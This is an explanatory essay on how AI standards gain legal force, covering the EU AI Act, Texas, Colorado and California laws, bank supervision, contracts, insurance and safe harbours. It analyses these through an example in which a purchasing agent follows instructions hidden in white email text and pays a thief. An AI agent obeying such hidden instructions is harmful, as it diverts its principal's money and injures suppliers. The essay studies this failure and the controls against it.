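Rival countries still work together on AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that in January 2025 a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, while the US standards body ANSI ran its secretariat. Consensus between rivals is slow, and it may produce recommendations where a single country would have written requirements. The delay seems worthwhile for a narrow matter like the format of a payment record, where both sides want their companies to trade.

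## How law and policy make standards binding

If NIST or SC 42 published the confirmation rule, which requires a person to confirm any change to a payee's bank account, a company could still ignore it without penalty. The rule gains force only when someone with power over the company attaches a consequence to following or ignoring it. A legislature can make compliance a legal defence, a regulator can ask about the rule during an inspection, and a customer can write it into a contract. Judges and insurers can use it to decide whether the company was careful enough.

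### Presumption of conformity in the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system meets a requirement if it follows a harmonised standard that covers the requirement and that the European Commission has cited in the Official Journal.

If a cybersecurity standard has been cited, the vendor of a recruitment agent can show that it followed the standard, and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. The vendor may instead prove compliance in another way, though this usually takes more work. If no standard has been cited, the vendor has to choose its own tests and persuade the authority that they are enough.

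The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements the standard covers. EN 18286 covers quality management, so following it doesn't help a vendor when an authority asks how often its agent obeys hidden instructions. If the committees don't deliver a standard, the Commission can write *common specifications*, which give the same presumption.

For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system before selling it. Providers of some biometric systems need an outside assessor unless they have followed the relevant standards. National authorities can later inspect any high-risk system and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), recent amendments give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

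Those amendments changed the dates. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators rushed them through so that they would take effect before the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. They took effect six days before that date. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the changes as a general pause, because several duties kept their original dates.

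| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people to disclose that they are AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions, and marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in certain products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys |

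The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties only after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with these two dates as the latest possible start. The final law fixes the dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. Providers would then have to prove compliance without a presumption of conformity.

### How agents fall under the Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. It classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, so a recruitment agent that ranks applicants is high-risk and the purchasing agent probably isn't. If the company started using its purchasing agent to screen job applicants, it would change the agent's purpose and take on a provider's duties. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, as the law firm Paul Weiss reports, so the treatment of borderline agents may still change.

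Oddly, simple software that sorts CVs can be high-risk under this approach, while an agent that can send out $10 million a month is not. The legislators chose the list to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not companies' finances.

Some duties apply anyway. The purchasing agent writes to suppliers' employees, so if its vendor sells it in the EU, the agent must make clear that it is AI unless this is obvious. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the amendments did not postpone this duty. The developer of the underlying model has had separate duties since August 2025, including providing technical documentation to vendors that build on the model. Article 40 also covers these duties, but until suitable standards exist, developers can show compliance by following an official code of practice.

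A high-risk agent already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A vendor that replaces its agent's model every few months could easily make such a change.

### The Texas defence tied to a NIST framework

A *safe harbour* is a legal rule protecting companies that follow a named standard or framework. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, contains a narrow one.

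The act bans a short list of AI uses, mostly where someone intends harm, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging crime. Only the attorney general can sue under it, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that can be fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that cannot.

A defendant can escape liability if it discovers the violation in one of four ways. One is an internal review, which counts only if the defendant substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework. The Profile, published in 2024, adapts the AI RMF to systems that generate text, images and other content. The statute requires the defendant to find the violation as well as comply with a framework, although a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig lists compliance with NIST's framework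 as a defence by itself.

Suppose a manager secretly instructs a recruitment agent to reject everyone over 50, and the company's internal review finds the instruction. The company has a defence if it also substantially complies with the NIST profile. A complete set of NIST documents would not be enough on its own if the company never looked at the agent's instructions.

A company is also protected, without having to follow any framework, if it discovers the violation through testing, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. If a rejected applicant complained before the internal review, for example, the company could have a defence even if it had never used NIST's framework. The legal benefit of following NIST is therefore fairly small.

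The documentation may be more useful during an investigation. After a complaint, the Texas attorney general can demand descriptions of a system's purpose, data, performance measures, known limits and monitoring. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, expect the act to expose many private companies to regulatory review. A company that had already recorded what its agent can do and how often it fails could answer such a demand in days.

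The diverted payment would not violate the Texas act, because neither the purchasing company nor its vendor intended a banned use.

### Colorado's repealed link to NIST and ISO

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that tied legal duties to standards much more strongly. It would have required companies using high-risk AI to have a risk management programme that took account of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework. A company that complied with one of these frameworks and also found and fixed its own violation would have had a defence.

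That law never took effect because the governor signed its replacement in May 2026, weeks before the start date (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) attributes the change to industry pressure, a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI, and the governor's doubts about the law's complexity. A company that had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 only for the Colorado defence would have lost that defence before it could use it.

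The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that materially influences important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May that x.AI's case could still delay the law. The new duties cover notices, documentation and human review, and do not refer to any NIST or ISO framework.

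Some of them still cover the same topics as a standard. Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years, and developers' records must include version numbers and lists of changes. A person who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for human review where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, relevant evidence and authority to overrule the system, and must not simply default to its output. An auditor could check whether reviewers do so with the measures of automation bias in Singapore's framework, such as how often reviewers overrule the agent.

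The law also divides liability for discrimination by relative fault. If a court awarded $100,000 and found the employer 70% responsible and the developer 30%, the employer would pay $70,000 and the developer $30,000. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. The law does not apply to the purchasing agent, because choosing and paying a business supplier is not one of the decisions it covers.

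### California's duty to publish

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), it requires large developers to publish how they have incorporated national and international standards and industry best practices. The requirement is slightly weaker in the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, where a developer must describe how it *approaches* incorporating them.

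A voluntary standard becomes binding when a developer publicly promises to use it. A developer does not have to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF, and it could probably comply with the law by explaining truthfully that it uses only part of either. But once it publishes a safety framework, it has to follow that framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

Brookings describes the law as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. For agents, this evidence will be limited. The frameworks have to address catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could fully comply with its framework and still sell a model that follows instructions hidden in white text in an email.

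### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework for the examiners who inspect them. The framework fills a gap that regulators left in April, when their revised guidance on the risks of banks' models explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports.

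The framework has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This principle suits the purchasing agent better than the AI Act's list of purposes does.

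The document includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors a bank could consider when it classifies a use, including the consequence of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, the agent's autonomy and the scope of its permissions. If a bank ran a copy of the purchasing agent, these factors would distinguish between its jobs, because the bank could correct a poorly worded email with another email but might never recover a payment to a thief.

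The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. *Human-in-the-loop* generally means a person reviews and approves an action before it happens. *Human-on-the-loop* means a person monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank could reasonably require approval for 40 changes of account details a month and use monitoring for 2,000 routine payments. Monitoring would suit the account changes poorly because the next payment might go out before the monitor noticed a problem.

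Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework sets no supervisory expectations, enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, and that banks do not have to assess themselves against it. The article also says that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk.

Banks will probably study the framework closely anyway. Examiners who read it can also criticise a bank for unsafe or unsound practices, which federal law prohibits. According to an opinion article in American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that earlier guidance on models counted as a rule under congressional review, despite its label. Examiners are likely to keep asking banks how they test and monitor agents, according to the same article. A bank without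 an answer would be in a weak position, even if it had broken no part of the framework.

Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published similar material for state examiners in September, with questions, lists of documents and risk tiers. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

The purchasing company is not a bank, but its bank may pass some of these questions on to it. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank's resilience plans may cover outside agents that reach it through its ordinary channels. The bank could, for instance, let agents submit payments only if the company confirms new payees by telephone.

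### Government purchasing

Governments can make a standard binding on vendors by buying only from those that follow it. A vendor can still ignore the standard, but it loses the contract.

For years, US defence contracts have required contractors that hold certain sensitive information to meet NIST's SP 800-171, a set of security requirements that NIST itself cannot enforce. For a long time, contractors mostly assessed themselves and reported a score between −203 and 110. MORSECORP reported 104. An outside consultant later put the score at −142, and the company was slow to correct its reported score. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims in a case that a whistleblower had started.

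The case shows that this route can make a false statement about a voluntary standard expensive. Its weakness is that the consequences came only after the government had relied on the statement. The Defense Department has since been phasing in assessments by outside bodies for many contracts.

In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI systems before using them, monitor them and arrange human oversight. In a companion memo, it told agencies to avoid depending on one vendor, partly by asking for portability. These instructions bind the agencies, which then have to put matching terms in their contracts. Because the instructions leave much of the technical detail open, two agencies could buy the same agent and ask its vendor for different evidence.

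If the purchasing agent's vendor wanted to sell to a federal agency, the agency could require a log of every change to a payee's account and a new set of attack tests for each model. The company using the agent is probably too small a customer to demand these itself, but it might then get them too.

### Negligence and contract law

Courts can give weight to a standard that no legislature has adopted. In a negligence case, the question is whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what careful companies do.

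Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test in an American case of 1947 about a drifting barge. A precaution is reasonable if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For the purchasing agent, the telephone calls take about 6.7 hours a month. At $40 an hour they cost $267, and they reduce the expected loss from $1,600 to $160:

$267 < $1,600 − $160 = $1,440

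The calls cost less than a fifth of what they save, so a company that skipped them would find it hard to argue that it had been careful. It would be even harder if a recognised standard required the calls.

Following common practice does not guarantee that the company will win either. In 1932, Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs had them at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. For the same reason, a company that lets agents change bank details could lose even if its competitors do the same.

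Supplier 88 has an easier claim in contract than in negligence, because the purchasing company still owes it $990. Courts have dealt with many similar thefts by criminals who emailed false bank details, and some have asked which side could best have prevented the loss. In a 2015 Florida case, a buyer of trucks received conflicting payment instructions and wired $570,000 to a thief. The court made the buyer bear the loss because a phone call to the seller would have exposed the fraud. If the white letters came from the supplier's own agent, the purchasing company could argue that the supplier should bear part of the loss.

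A court has also used voluntary guidance to decide who bears the loss when thieves take money from a bank account. In 2010 criminals stole $440,000 from Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, with a single fraudulent transfer. The company had twice declined its bank's offer to require a second person's approval for transfers. In 2014 a federal appeals court used guidance from bank regulators to judge whether the bank's security was commercially reasonable, and ruled for the bank. An owner who declined a similar control for an AI agent could face the same argument for bearing the loss.

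Few legal decisions concern AI itself. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own false statement about a refund, and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. If the purchasing company blamed its agent, that argument would probably fail too.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive ties liability more directly to mandatory requirements. It covers software sold after 9 December 2026, and courts must presume that a product is defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm. But it compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it would not help supplier 88.

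### Insurance

An insurer can make a control binding by refusing to pay claims when the control wasn't followed. Some crime policies cover payments diverted by fraud only if the insured company first confirmed the payee's new account by calling a number already on file. Under such a policy, the company must make that call to be able to recover its money, even if no law requires it.

Insurers ask about a company's controls before selling it a policy and check them again after a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the cyber policy of a manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had falsely said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, wherever the policy required it. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, and the company lost its cover for the attack.

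This gives companies a stronger reason to keep a control working than to document it once. However, insurers care about losses they would have to pay. If a company's policy covers its own financial losses but not the supplier's, the insurer has little reason to ask about harm to the supplier. Insurers can also decline to cover losses involving AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

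### What each party must show after the diverted payment

The table below applies these routes to the $990 that reached the thief, assuming that the company operates in the United States and that the vendor and the developer also sell in the EU.

| Route | Purchasing company | Agent's vendor | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nothing | The agent discloses that it is AI | Documentation for vendors |
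| Texas and Colorado laws | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | It follows its published framework, if it is a large frontier developer |
| Bank supervision | Whatever its bank asks about new payees | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |
| Government purchasing | Nothing, unless it sells to the government | It meets the terms of any government contract | The same |
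| Contract and negligence | It paid supplier 88, or the supplier should bear the loss; it took reasonable care | It kept its promises, tested the agent and warned of known weaknesses | It kept its promises to the vendor and disclosed known weaknesses |
| Insurance | An employee made the required call | Its answers to its own insurer were true | The same |

Most laws written specifically for AI require nothing from the company that lost control of the payment. The parties would settle the loss through older contract law and the company's insurance policy, and a contract may cap the vendor's liability at a few months' fees. A standard on confirming bank details would therefore matter mostly as evidence or as a contract term.

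### Safe harbours

A legislature that wants more than this can choose among several designs. A safe harbour is the easiest to pass because it doesn't require anyone to do anything. Ohio's 2018 data protection law gives companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Connecticut adopted a weaker version in 2021 that protects companies only from punitive damages, which courts add as punishment, so victims can still recover what they lost.

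Critics object that safe harbours reward paperwork. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a similar bill in 2024, arguing that it would encourage companies to do the minimum. The purchasing company's risk file supports this worry, since the file could list an expected loss of $160 even though a thief could steal $15,840 a month by splitting the payments.

The effect of a legal defence depends heavily on what a company must do to earn it. Suppose the company must compensate its suppliers for every theft unless it qualifies for a complete defence under a new law. One version of the law requires only a set of risk documents, which cost $200 a month to maintain. The other requires a log showing that the company made the calls.

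| Rule | What the company does | Company's expected monthly cost | Suppliers' expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no defence | Makes the calls | $427 | $0 |
| Defence for documents | Writes documents and skips the calls | $200 | $1,600 |
| Defence for a working control | Makes the calls | $267 | $160 |

The defence for documents leaves suppliers much worse off than no defence. The best reply to the critics is that the defence for a working control avoids most of this damage. A law could require evidence that the control was working on the day of the theft, and let a court reject a defence based only on policies. Suppliers would still bear $160 a month that the company would have paid under full liability. Connecticut's approach removes that cost to victims but gives companies less reason to take part.

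Supporters can reply that full liability rarely exists in practice, because many victims never learn what happened or find a lawsuit too expensive. If the company expects to compensate only 10% of the losses, skipping the calls would cost it $160 a month and making them would cost $283, so it would skip them. This weakens the case for ordinary liability, but also the case for safe harbours, because companies that do not expect to pay for harm have little use for a defence. Even a complete defence would reduce the cost of making the calls only to $267, which is still more than $160.

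### A legal minimum with standards for the detail

A legislature can instead require the confirmation and leave the method to a standard. The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985, and Article 40 of the AI Act does the same for AI. For the confirmation rule, the standard would define the log entry, the acceptable ways to confirm, and the test an auditor should run.

The penalty does not have to be large. In the example where the company expects to pay for only 10% of losses, the calls would be the cheaper choice if the expected penalty were more than $123 a month. A 1% chance of inspection each month and a $12,500 fine would be enough, but without inspections the legal minimum would have no more effect than advice.

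The usual objection to mandates is that they lock in weak practices, and US workplace safety rules are an example. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted hundreds of existing limits on workers' exposure to chemicals, many of them from a voluntary list of 1968. It tried to update many of these limits in 1989, but a court struck down the update in 1992. Most of the old limits are still in force, although OSHA itself calls many of them outdated and the voluntary list has changed many times since.

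The law could state only the lasting duty and leave details that age quickly, such as lists of test attacks, to the standard. The legislature could also require a review every three years. A court can still find that a careful company would have done more than the minimum, as one did in the case of the tugboat radios.

A law can also refer to the latest version of a standard, as Texas does with NIST's profile. This keeps the reference up to date, but it lets another body change the law's effect without a legislative vote. When the White House told NIST in 2025 to remove certain topics from its framework, it could also influence what a company in Texas needs for its defence. For this reason, US federal rules that incorporate a standard generally name one edition, but they can then go out of date. A workable compromise is to name an edition and let a public official approve the next one within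 a year, after taking comments.

For agents that make payments, a legal minimum seems better than a safe harbour because the duty is clear, the control costs little to implement, and the people it protects often cannot tell in advance which companies have it. A safe harbour could still supplement the minimum, for example by reducing penalties for companies that exceed it and report their own failures.

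### Licensing

Under licensing, nobody may sell or use a system until an authority approves it, and standards become part of the application. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises many technical standards for medical devices, and a manufacturer that declares conformity with one can often submit less test data. An official still examines the application before patients use the device. The other two designs do not guarantee a review before use.

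Licensing would be slow for ordinary agents. The FDA aims to decide on a common type of device application within 90 days of review time. If reviewing an agent took that long, a developer that releases a new model every two and a half months would replace the model before the authority approved it. If 10,000 companies each had their own set-up and each review took 20 hours, one round of reviews would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 100 officials. Licensing the vendor's standard product would be quicker, but the official would not see permissions that a customer added later, such as permission to edit bank details.

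The FDA has a partial solution to the problem of speed. A manufacturer can submit a plan for making and testing future changes to its AI software. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An authority could similarly let a vendor replace its agent's model if the new version withstood an agreed set of fresh attacks.

Licensing may protect large developers from competition, because they can afford license applications more easily than small developers can. This drawback is easier to justify for a few systems whose failure could kill people or disable a power grid than for software that buys air filters.

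The United States has moved some way towards government approval of the most advanced models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to these models up to 30 days before release, but the order explicitly does not require a licence. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not tell which standards, if any, a model had to meet. Developers who have not seen the requirements cannot prepare for them, and customers learn little from knowing that a model passed.
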